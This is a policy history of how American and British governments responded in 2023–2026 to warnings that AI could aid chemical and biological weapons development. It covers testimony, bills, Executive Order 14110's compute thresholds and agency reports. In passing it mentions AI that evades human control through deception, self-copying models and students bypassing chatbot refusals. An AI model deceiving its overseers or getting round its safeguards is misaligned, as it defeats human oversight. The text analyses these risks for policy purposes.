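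In October 2023 a Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy was a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose followers favour data-driven giving and worry about threats to human survival.

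The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, three senators leading work on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow, and Young's worked on biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

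Open Philanthropy also gave the think tank RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on AI risks and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House and became a trustee of Anthropic that September. In April his colleague Jeff Alstott, one of the witnesses who frightened Romney, circulated a plan for licensing AI developers and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff.

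Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Those named in the article disagreed:

- Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said it had played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows, and that it also funded people who did not share its concerns about catastrophe.
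- Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme pursued no policy goals and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. An Open Philanthropy document from 2022 had, however, said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", while also valuing ideological diversity.
- RAND said its rules stopped any funder from influencing its conclusions.
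- Heinrich's office said the senator decided his own policy, and Young's said his fellow had little to do with AI.

Fortune (2023) went too far in saying that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". Horizon listed its fellows on its website, although a reader would have had to trace the money behind them. Supporters and critics agreed that the fellows were welcome because Congress had too few staff who understood the technology.

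Republicans later took up the criticism. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the top Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, demanded that RAND explain its part in drafting President Biden's AI order and cited Matheny's positions at Anthropic and Horizon. He complained of censorship and favours to large companies. In the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. In 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

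The network helps explain how quickly the subject reached congressional offices, and why people so often discussed AI and biosecurity together, because one funder was paying for both. It explains less well where the fear came from, since American officials had called bioweapons easy since the 1980s and a Swiss government laboratory prompted the chemistry experiment of 2022.

The grants did not guarantee agreement either. In January 2024 RAND concluded that the language models then available did not increase the risk of a biological attack, according to ITIF's *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*, a think-tank commentary against early regulation. Batalis, who works at a Georgetown University centre that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely, told Transformer that basic biosecurity measures would do more good than AI-specific ones. After President Biden's advisers left, the Trump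 administration included biosecurity in its 2025 AI Action Plan. By then the issue no longer depended on one set of officials, though nobody can know whether it would have gained prominence as quickly in 2023 without the fellows and the grants.

### Who gains from the warning

When a company warns that its product is dangerously powerful, it also advertises the product. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told Politico that the message to lawmakers was to be terrified and to trust only the people delivering it. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, expected licensing to entrench the few companies able to comply. The warnings could also hurt competitors that publish their models' weights, because they cannot recall the weights once they are released. ITIF noted that some experts had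 called for a ban on open models before anyone had studied the risk closely.

Raji also worried that talk of catastrophe would crowd out attention to bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. RAND's spokesman answered that analysts could study both. Venkatasubramanian doubted that Congress could address both, since it might legislate on AI only once before losing interest. Congress has since given no agency broad authority over AI to deal with either catastrophic risks or these other harms, so its record doesn't show who was right.

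Levine replied that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic most and spare smaller developers. Both companies warned about biology, but they differed on licensing. OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked Congress for it, while Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had publicly opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

Anthropic has also spent money acting on its concern. Amodei wrote that filters that block weapons-related answers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. He worried that competitors would drop their filters to save money, and thought it might soon be time for a law aimed at bioweapons. Such a law would appeal to a company that sincerely feared an attack, but also to one that wanted its rivals to bear the same costs.

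## Testimony and bills in the US Congress, 2023–2024

Dario Amodei had been asking for binding rules since at least 25 July 2023, when he testified to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Four days earlier, Anthropic and six other companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, called those commitments "unspecific and unenforceable" and wanted the hearing to help senators write laws. His colleagues had introduced several bills on AI, biological weapons and synthetic DNA the previous week, so Amodei's testimony cannot have prompted them.

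### What Amodei told the senators

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) divided the risks of AI into three periods. He placed problems with bias, privacy and misinformation in the present, and AI that escapes human control further in the future. He focused on the period in between, two to three years ahead, when he expected AI to be good enough at science and engineering that people could misuse it to cause large-scale destruction, particularly through biology.

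His evidence was the six-month study that Gryphon Scientific had led for Anthropic. He said that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks, and that current models could fill in some of those steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them.

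Amodei based the extrapolation on growth in the resources that go into AI. He estimated that developers were using two to five times as many chips each year, that chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and that algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Together, these rates multiply to roughly six- to twentyfold growth a year. But they measure the resources behind a model, and he gave the senators no figures on how quickly models were getting better at weapons questions. Gryphon's comparison of older and newer models, which Rocco Casagrande described to the Senate that December, was better evidence on that point. Amodei deliberately described the biology only in general terms and offered senators private briefings.

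In writing, he limited the forecast to a world without "appropriate guardrails and mitigations". The transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) shows that he left that condition out of his opening statement but restored it in his last answer to Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican. In that answer, he gave the date as 2025 or 2026, with "some chance of 2024", and predicted "a really bad time" if nothing restrained what people could do with AI.

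Amodei made three recommendations:

- Secure the supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the servers that store finished models.
- Require new models to pass safety tests during training and before release, with weapons and other national security risks first in line.
- Pay for research on how to test, mainly through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency.

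He accepted that strict tests might substantially slow AI development and that this might be necessary. His colleague Jack Clark had opposed licensing a month earlier, but requiring every model to pass a test before sale is close to licensing each product.

The other two witnesses worried more about losing control of AI. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, wrote in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) that he and other leading researchers now expected human-level AI much sooner than before. He asked for licences, and for non-profit laboratories where AI researchers would develop defences with specialists in biological and chemical weapons. He also wanted governments to stop companies from publishing the largest models. On this point he quoted his colleague Geoffrey Hinton, who had asked whether anyone would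 allow open-source nuclear bombs.

Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, wanted a regulator that could take any model off the market if it broke set rules, for example by helping terrorists build biological weapons. He argued that a company facing that penalty would have to understand its own systems or risk going out of business.

Senators spent much of the questioning on other subjects. Hawley asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, chip factories in Taiwan and the pay of contractors in Kenya. Amy Klobuchar asked about faked election videos and Marsha Blackburn about musicians' livelihoods. Blumenthal returned to biology, but he combined the witnesses' warnings when he imagined an AI that could "on its own, develop a pandemic virus". Amodei's medium-term warning was about a person misusing a tool. Legislation could address such misuse with tests and safeguards for particular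 weapons, but runaway AI would require rules covering behaviour that nobody had asked for.

Blumenthal also asked whether a law should set qualifications for testers, since he had heard that one company used graduate students for work that Anthropic gave to biosecurity experts. Amodei agreed that testers needed great expertise, but he thought it mattered more that the rules could change as people learned which tests worked.

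### The forecast, three years later

The two-to-three-year period in Amodei's forecast ended in July 2026. He was right that models' knowledge of biology would soon increase greatly. By 2025 the best models outscored virologists on written laboratory problems. In May 2025, 22 months after the hearing, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter weapons safeguards as a precaution.

The prediction that models would supply every missing piece has been less accurate. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is a fair test of what Amodei described, because it took place almost exactly two years after the hearing and used models with their safety filters off. It found no clear benefit for beginners, but it was small, and its results do not extend to trained biologists or to the stronger models of 2026. His earliest date, 2024, looks wrong, since RAND found in January of that year that the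 models then available added no risk.

The absence of a major attack does little to show whether Amodei's forecast was right. He predicted what AI would be able to do if safeguards were missing, and the companies then added safeguards. That condition was reasonable, but it makes the forecast hard to refute just by waiting.

### Studies and strategies

Senators Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, announced the first two bills on 18 July 2023. The Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act would have required the health department's preparedness office to assess the risks. According to *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats*, from Budd's office, the second bill would have required a public health strategy for the misuse of AI, especially with biological or chemical weapons.

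Neither bill placed any duty on an AI company. Senator Edward Markey's office (2023) listed four endorsers of the first: the Institute for Progress (IFP, a Washington think tank), the Federation of American Scientists, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Congress Docket's pages on the *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* and the strategy bill show that both went to the Senate health committee and stayed there.

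On 20 July the committee took up part of the idea when it approved a renewal of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, the law behind many federal emergency health programmes. The U.S. Senate's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness and Response Act* (2023) would have required the health department to commission a National Academies study of how AI, including open-source models, might affect health security. The study would have had to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

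The bill would have given the academies two years to report and the department another year to explain what it had done in response. If Congress had passed it at the end of 2023, the academies' report would have arrived around early 2026 and the department's in 2027. That would have been far too slow if Amodei's forecast was right.

### From mandatory DNA screening to guidance

Two bills on synthetic DNA appeared in the same week. Markey and Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, proposed the stronger one. The U.S. Senate's *Securing Gene Synthesis Act* (2023) would have required sellers of made-to-order DNA and RNA, and makers of the machines that produce them, to screen for misuse. The health department would have checked their compliance. Federal agencies and recipients of federal money would have had to buy only from suppliers that passed this check, and violators could have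 lost research funding.

John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, joined Budd on a milder Senate bill, the *Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act*. It would have given the health department a year to update its voluntary guidance for companies.

In *Request for Comment on PAHPA Reauthorization Discussion Draft* (10 July 2023), the Johns Hopkins center asked the health committee for regulation, but the committee chose guidance. Senator Edward Markey's office credited the resulting section of the pandemic bill to the Markey–Eshoo proposal, but the section does not require screening, and its opening is nearly word for word that of the Hickenlooper–Budd bill.

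It did contain a plan for a regularly updated list of dangerous sequences. Arielle D'Souza warned in IFP's *Using PAHPA to Address Biosecurity Threats* (2023) that the list "may do more harm than good", because it could spread sensitive genetic information without stopping any company from making the sequences. She asked Congress to extend the screening rule in President Biden's new executive order, which covered federal buyers, to private buyers as well.

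The health department updated its guidance in 2023 without waiting for Congress. The following April, staff of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (2024) pointed out that the new guidance was still voluntary and differed from the industry's own.

Neither DNA bill depended on AI, and people had been proposing DNA screening for years, but AI gave supporters a new argument. In an April 2024 letter published by Representative Julia Brownley's office (2024), members of Congress called screening "a critical checkpoint" between a model's information and a physical weapon.

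### Licences, closed forums and a roadmap

At the July hearing, Blumenthal listed licensing, independent testing and a new agency among the ideas he hoped both parties would support. In September 2023 he and Hawley published a framework that would have required companies to get a licence from an independent body before developing advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Licence holders would have had to test models before release and report incidents. Weapons were one of its many concerns, which also included children's safety, consumer rights and the right to sue. The two senators did not turn the framework into a bill before that Congress ended.

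Separately, Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held nine AI Insight Forums that autumn with Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. The forums were closed to reporters and the public, so the written statements are the best guide to what participants argued. One came from Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of very advanced AI. According to MIRI (2024), Bourgon warned of a significant chance that such systems would threaten humanity's existence.

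The four senators published a roadmap in May 2024. They supported safeguards against dangerous synthetic pathogens and funding for agencies to assess and reduce CBRN threats that AI might worsen. They left committees to work out when the law should require testing of AI systems before release. The roadmap focused more on spending than on regulation and included no finished bill.

### A regulator for four dangers

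A month before the roadmap, Senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran (Republicans), Jack Reed (Democrat) and Angus King (independent) had sent Schumer's group a narrower plan. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, Reed's office describes it as the first congressional framework to deal only with extreme risks. The plan covered biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats and would have put the hardware, development and release of frontier models under federal oversight. The senators proposed a starting threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, which would have exempted most developers.

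Limiting the plan to four dangers avoided arguments about bias, copyright and jobs, but it also left out loss of control, which had worried Bengio and Russell most. In *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), MIRI welcomed the plan but wanted it to cover loss of control too, because an autonomous system could cause a catastrophe even when its users meant well.

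The senators turned the framework into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, on 19 December 2024. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, joined them as a fifth sponsor. Her office's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* lists the bill's subjects as chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department.

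The bill was unlikely to pass, since that Congress had two weeks left and Romney was retiring. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "launchpad for action next Congress".

### Why the bills failed, and what outlived them

None of these bills reached a vote on the Senate floor. Most bills in any Congress never leave committee, so their failure is poor evidence that senators rejected the warning. The proposals on studies and DNA had the best chance because they were part of the pandemic reauthorization bill, which Congress was under pressure to pass.

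The pandemic bill then stalled over COVID. Axios (2024) reported that Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, objected to renewing the programme unchanged because of how the government had handled the disease and promoted vaccines. Congress extended some of the old law's powers for short periods.

Negotiators put a new version of the committee's bill into a spending package on 17 December 2024. The table of contents (U.S. Congress, 2024) lists no section on AI threats or gene synthesis, but it still lists the section on research in countries of concern, which had been between those two in the committee's bill. By then the executive branch had updated the DNA guidance and commissioned its own academies study, which may have made the missing sections seem unnecessary.

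Donald Trump, JD Vance and Elon Musk attacked the package almost at once, and it collapsed, according to BioCentury's *Trump, Musk sink spending bill, which aimed to extend pediatric review vouchers* (2024). The replacement extended only some of the preparedness powers, according to *December* (2024), a funding update from ASTHO, the association of state health officials. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, marks the committee's bill as dead on 3 January 2025, the last day of that Congress.

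The executive branch took up several of these ideas, but it still needed a statute to make every private DNA seller screen its orders or every AI company test its models.

| Proposal in Congress | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Academies study of AI threats | The 2023 executive order commissioned one on AI and biosecurity |
| Federal assessment of AI and weapons | The same order led to the Homeland Security study of CBRN risks |
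| Updated DNA screening guidance | The health department issued it in 2023, still voluntary |
| Screened DNA for federally funded buyers | The White House made it a funding condition in 2024 |
| Safety tests before a model's release | Companies agreed to government testing voluntarily, through an institute at NIST |
| Mandatory screening by all DNA sellers | Senators proposed it again in 2026 |

The same think tanks and biosecurity centres were recommending these measures widely, so the overlap does not show that the White House copied the bills. The link to the 2026 screening bill is more direct. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which supports that bill, traces it to the Markey–Eshoo proposal of 2023.

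## The 2023 US executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, while the Senate's bills on AI, DNA and pandemics were still awaiting a vote. The order, which fills 36 pages in the Federal Register (*Executive Order 14110*, 2023), covered jobs, privacy, discrimination and immigration as well as weapons. It addressed CBRN weapons mainly in its definition of the most powerful models, a section on CBRN threats and instructions about federal data. The main new obligation for AI companies was to send the government information. The order did not ban any model or require a licence to release one.

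### Which models the order covered

The order's central term is "dual-use foundation model". A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks, and "dual-use" means that it has both peaceful and harmful applications. A model had to meet all of these conditions:

- It learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which a model trains by predicting parts of the data and nobody has to label it.
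- It had at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- It worked in a wide range of contexts.
- It was very good at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety, or somebody could easily modify it to become so.

The order listed three examples of such tasks, with CBRN weapons first. A model would qualify by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, obtain or use these weapons. The other examples were powerful automated cyberattacks and evading human control through deception.

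The focus on non-experts matched the early demonstrations, which had mostly tested what a chatbot could do for a beginner. The order referred to "lowering" a barrier but gave no baseline, so it left open whether a model had to help more than a search engine would, which is the question of marginal risk.

A model met the order's definition even if its maker had added safeguards against misuse. That was sensible, because the MIT students had got past some chatbots' refusals with tricks they found online.

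### The duty to report

Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting information from companies that were developing these models or intended to. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the work from sophisticated attackers, and who held the finished model's parameters. They also had to report red-teaming results and what they had done to make the model safer. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

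The order required NIST, the federal measurement agency, to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the manipulation of real or virtual events, and models that copy themselves. Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons were in the definition but not in this interim list. The interim requirement applied only to tests that companies had chosen to run.

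Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets a president demand information from companies to study whether American industry can support national defence, a term that includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. But this power to gather information gave officials no clear way to stop a company from releasing a model that worried them.

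### Two thresholds and a worked example

The order let the Commerce Department decide which models companies had to report. Until it did, they had to report any model trained using more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, meaning the order of the building blocks in DNA, RNA or proteins.

The general limit, above which companies had to report, was meant for future models. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), no developer had officially reported a model above it by July 2024. GPT-4, which the MIT students had questioned about viruses, was trained with an estimated 2.2 × 10^25 operations, less than a quarter of the limit (*Data-Centric AI Governance*, 2024). Yet CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, had named GPT-4 as an example of what the order meant by a dual-use foundation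 model. A limit that high made sense only if the serious danger lay in later models, as both Amodei and Casagrande had told Congress.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about two publicly available models above 10^26 operations in April 2025 and forecast 81 by the end of 2028, with a range of 45 to 148. Most companies keep their training compute secret, so such counts depend on outside estimates.

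Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of training data can make a rough estimate:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a small unit of data, such as part of a word or one building block of a protein. For each token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

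xTrimoPGLM-100B is a protein model built by Tsinghua University and BioMap, a Chinese biotechnology company. It has 100 billion parameters (10^11) and trained on one trillion tokens (10^12):

6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 operations

The model therefore used six times the compute set as the biological threshold, but less than a hundredth of the general one. *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives the same figure. Training ran on 768 Nvidia chips from January to June 2023.

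Evo 2, described in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), is a more recent American example. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about nine trillion DNA base pairs. If each base pair counts as one token, the formula gives about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, 22 times the biological threshold. The requirement to report such a model had ended by the time *Nature* published the work in March 2026.

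### Why biology had a lower threshold

A single threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed specialised biological models. Even in 2026, the largest biology-specific training runs in Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* used about 10^24 operations, roughly a hundredth of the compute used for frontier models. If a design tool can be dangerous at that size, it needs a separate threshold.

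In comments to NIST, SecureBio argued that such tools could help skilled people develop biological weapons more dangerous than natural pathogens, which would raise the "ceiling" of harm. Sandbrink had given a similar warning about design tools. Epoch AI found that training compute for biological models had risen eight- to tenfold a year for six years, and that more than a dozen models were already within a factor of ten of the threshold.

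But even 10^23 was far too high to catch many useful design tools. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) gives the example of RoseTTAFold, a popular program for predicting protein shapes. Training it took eight chips, four weeks and about $10,000. The training used at most 3.7 × 10^20 operations, at least 270 times fewer than the threshold. Governments can watch for training runs that need thousands of advanced chips, but they would struggle to track every laboratory that has eight of them.

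Compute may also be the wrong thing to measure. Epoch AI surveyed 1,196 biological models and concluded that data availability and quality limited the field more than compute did, and that compute might matter even less for capabilities related to misuse. *Data-Centric AI Governance* called the 10^26 figure arbitrary and pointed out that better training methods can produce equally capable models with fewer operations.

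The word "primarily" created another gap. Galactica-120B, a language model for science, was trained with more than 10^23 operations and on some biological data, but Epoch AI thought the lower threshold probably did not apply because most of the model's data was text. Epoch AI also estimated that a general model trained with 10^25 operations could be trained on all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences and still be covered by neither threshold.

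The order also placed the reporting duty on "companies", although universities produce most published biological models. Commerce later proposed a definition of "company" that could include academic institutions, but limited the reporting rule to people and organisations in the United States or subject to its laws. xTrimoPGLM, the one model that researchers had placed above the biological threshold by early 2024, came from China.

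*AI and biosecurity* (2024) proposed a different test, which would cover biological models trained with very large amounts of compute and data, as well as smaller ones trained on especially sensitive biological data. This test fits the danger better, because a model trained on the properties of dangerous viruses is a more obvious concern than a larger one trained on harmless enzymes. But it is harder to administer. Officials would have to decide which data are sensitive and then find out who had used them, whereas a developer can calculate compute before training starts. The 10^23 threshold was a reasonable first screen but a poor measure of how dangerous a model was.

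### The Homeland Security report

The order's section on CBRN threats focused particularly on biological weapons. It gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to assess how people could misuse AI to make CBRN weapons and how AI could help counter them. The department also had to recommend ways to regulate or oversee risky models, including requirements for safety tests.

The Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office finished a 24-page report in late April 2024 and released it on 21 June, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The office concentrated on chemical and biological threats. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, told Nover in *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* that AI had made more progress in those fields. The Energy Department was preparing a separate classified report on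 nuclear and radiological threats.

The office found that public AI tools could make it easier for attackers to learn how to develop and deliver chemical and biological weapons. According to Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024), the office was also concerned that AI could make weaknesses in existing security rules more dangerous. Attackers still needed a laboratory, but cloud laboratories might let them order work remotely and perhaps anonymously.

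As Axios reported in *DHS* (2024), the office noted that some chemical and biological models often failed or invented answers, although it expected them to improve. It also thought AI could help detect attacks, trace their source and check whether countries were obeying weapons treaties.

FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* lists many of the recommendations. The office wanted to keep some sensitive data, such as genetic sequences linked to what makes a pathogen harmful, out of public databases that AI could learn from. It proposed standards for deciding when a chatbot's answer is too dangerous, identity checks for customers of high-risk tools, and a common process for outside experts to test models before release. It also wanted developers to restrict access to biological design tools and to software that plans how to make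 chemicals.

None of this was binding, and Callahan told Nover that the department was not asking for new powers "in the first instance". She preferred to start with voluntary commitments and existing laws, such as export controls, but she wished the federal security standards for chemical plants were still in effect. She told FedScoop that the AI companies all wanted to do a good job on safety but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job."

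News coverage led with the warning that AI could help attackers, but Callahan said studying the subject had made her "more sanguine". Physically making a weapon was still hard, and model developers were willing to cooperate. She also thought the technology was young enough for the government to set standards early.

### Energy's tools and other agency tasks

The order gave the Energy Department 270 days to plan tools and test environments for evaluating AI models. The tools had to detect outputs that could pose nuclear, biological or chemical threats, help weapons spread to other countries, or endanger infrastructure and energy supplies. They also had to assess what models might soon be able to do. The department was to develop safeguards as well, but the order provided no funding and made the work depend on money Congress had already provided.

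The Department of Energy was the obvious choice for the nuclear work because it runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, whose staff have access to the classified information needed to judge an AI model's answers.

The order also required a review of what AI models could learn from the government's own data. A council of federal data officials had 270 days to write guidelines for checking whether releasing a dataset could help someone develop CBRN weapons. Agencies then had another 180 days to review their data and address the most serious risks. If the council used all its time, those reviews were due on 22 January 2025, two days after President Trump revoked the order.

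Other tasks included the DNA screening framework, a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity, and a review of open-weight models. The order also directed the Department of Homeland Security to develop a way to stress-test DNA sellers' screening systems and to report the results every year.

### The reporting rule

The Commerce Department began a mandatory survey of companies on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. In September, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting system in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register.

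Companies would have had to report every quarter any training run above 10^26 operations that they planned for the next six months. Officials would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or computing clusters, and that the survey would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. The rule did not apply the biological threshold of 10^23 operations, and Commerce planned to deal with models above it in "a separate survey".

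The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) mentioned tests for CBRN weapons in its second paragraph. In the rule itself, officials wrote first about the armed forces. Manufacturers were already using AI in aircraft, tanks and missile launchers, so the government needed to know which models were available, reliable and hard to hack. Officials discussed adversaries or terrorists using a model to develop weapons only after that. The emphasis differed because, under the Defense Production Act, Commerce had to present the reports as a study of the defence industry.

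In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, Chaudhry (2024) asked Commerce to go further. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, he requested broader quarterly reports on red-teaming, a confidential channel for workers to share concerns, and a registry of large collections of chips. The rule was still a proposal in a copy that AGORA (2024), a database of AI policy documents, collected in mid-November.

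### The October 2024 memorandum

The order had also called for a memorandum on AI and national security. Biden issued it on 24 October 2024, less than two weeks before the presidential election. The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) divided the testing of AI models among several agencies:

- **The AI Safety Institute**, part of NIST, would lead unclassified tests for biological, chemical and cyber dangers and for models acting on their own. It had 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release.
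- **The National Security Agency** had 120 days to develop classified tests of whether models could speed up cyberattacks.
- **The National Nuclear Security Administration**, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, had 120 days to try to develop nuclear and radiological tests. It then had to evaluate a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it, including with modifications that might make it more capable.
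- **The Energy Department, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute** had 210 days to plan classified chemical and biological tests. Energy was to start a pilot project within 270 days.

The plan for the chemical and biological tests had to include ways to keep anyone from mistaking them for work on offensive weapons. The weapons treaties allow defensive research, but a secret government project testing whether AI can help make a pathogen could easily look like a violation.

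These plans were more specific about testing than the 2023 order and covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon. But companies could still refuse to take part, because the AI Safety Institute's tests were voluntary. Its task of testing two models was "subject to private sector cooperation".

The timing was a more immediate problem. The earliest deadline for any of the tests was 21 February 2025, a month after President Trump took office, so another administration would have to carry out the memorandum's programme.

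Documents that agencies had already finished survived the change of government better than duties that needed continuing orders from the White House:

| Task | Deadline | Result | What remained after 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce: collect reports from AI developers | 28 January 2024 | Survey in January 2024; permanent rule proposed in September | No reporting duty under the order |
| Defense: commission an academies study | 27 February 2024 | Study commissioned | The published study |
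| Homeland Security: report on AI and CBRN | 27 April 2024 | Finished in April, public in June | A public report with non-binding advice |
| White House science office: DNA screening framework | 27 April 2024 | Published 29 April 2024 | A framework that President Trump had told agencies in May 2025 to revise or replace |
| Energy: plan tools for testing models | 26 July 2024 | More detailed nuclear testing tasks in the October memorandum | Any further work left to the new administration |
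| White House: draft a national security memorandum | 26 July 2024 | Issued 24 October 2024 | Voluntary testing through the AI Safety Institute, renamed CAISI |

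## Britain's frontier AI programme and the international meetings

While President Biden's staff worked on the 2023 order, the British government was trying to get other countries to agree on which AI risks mattered most. In July 2023, as president of the UN Security Council, Britain held the council's first formal meeting on AI. James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, called it "historic" in his speech, *United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*. Britain was also preparing a summit at Bletchley Park for that autumn. Over the following year, governments moved towards naming chemical and biological weapons in their joint texts on AI, then moved away from doing so after May 2024.

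### A taskforce, three papers and a speech

The UK government had given £100 million to a new Foundation Model Taskforce and said safety research would be one of its main jobs before the summit. Ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, ran it. His advisers included AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and national security officials such as the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In October the taskforce hired Gryphon Scientific, which had tested Claude for Anthropic. Some of Britain's advice therefore came from the same small group that had alarmed Washington. The taskforce soon became the AI Safety Institute, which tests models for the government.

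A week before the summit, the government published three papers on AI risk. The most specific about weapons was *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*, which drew on assessments by the intelligence agencies. Officials wrote that violent groups could use generative AI to assemble knowledge for attacks, including chemical, biological and radiological ones. They expected other obstacles to remain, such as obtaining components, equipment and tacit knowledge, but these obstacles had been declining, and officials thought AI could speed up the decline. They also judged that, until 2025, AI was more likely to amplify existing dangers than to create new ones. This assessment was more careful than most public warnings that year because it considered practical barriers and specified a time period.

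Prime Minister Rishi Sunak presented the papers in a speech on 26 October. He warned that AI "could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons", and named this risk before terrorism, cyberattacks, fraud and loss of control. He told the public not to lose sleep over the most extreme risks. He did not propose a law, arguing that governments should not rush to regulate something they did not yet understand. He said they should build the ability to test models themselves, because companies could not be left to assess their own.

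### What the countries agreed at Bletchley

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the summit's joint text, doesn't contain the word "weapon". The governments wrote that substantial risks could come from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". They said they were "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and were also concerned that AI could amplify disinformation. In the next sentence, they warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

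The declaration contains nothing else on CBRN. It doesn't mention chemical, radiological or nuclear dangers, and it mentions biology only as the name of an industry. "Such risks" covers both misuse and loss of control, so a reader can't tell whether the governments had in mind a terrorist with a chatbot, an expert with a design tool or a poorly supervised automated laboratory. The vagueness probably made agreement easier, since the signatories included the United States, China, India and Saudi Arabia. The declaration was broader than Sunak's speech in one useful respect, because it covered specialised AI with dangerous capabilities as well as general-purpose models, so governments could read it as including biological design tools.

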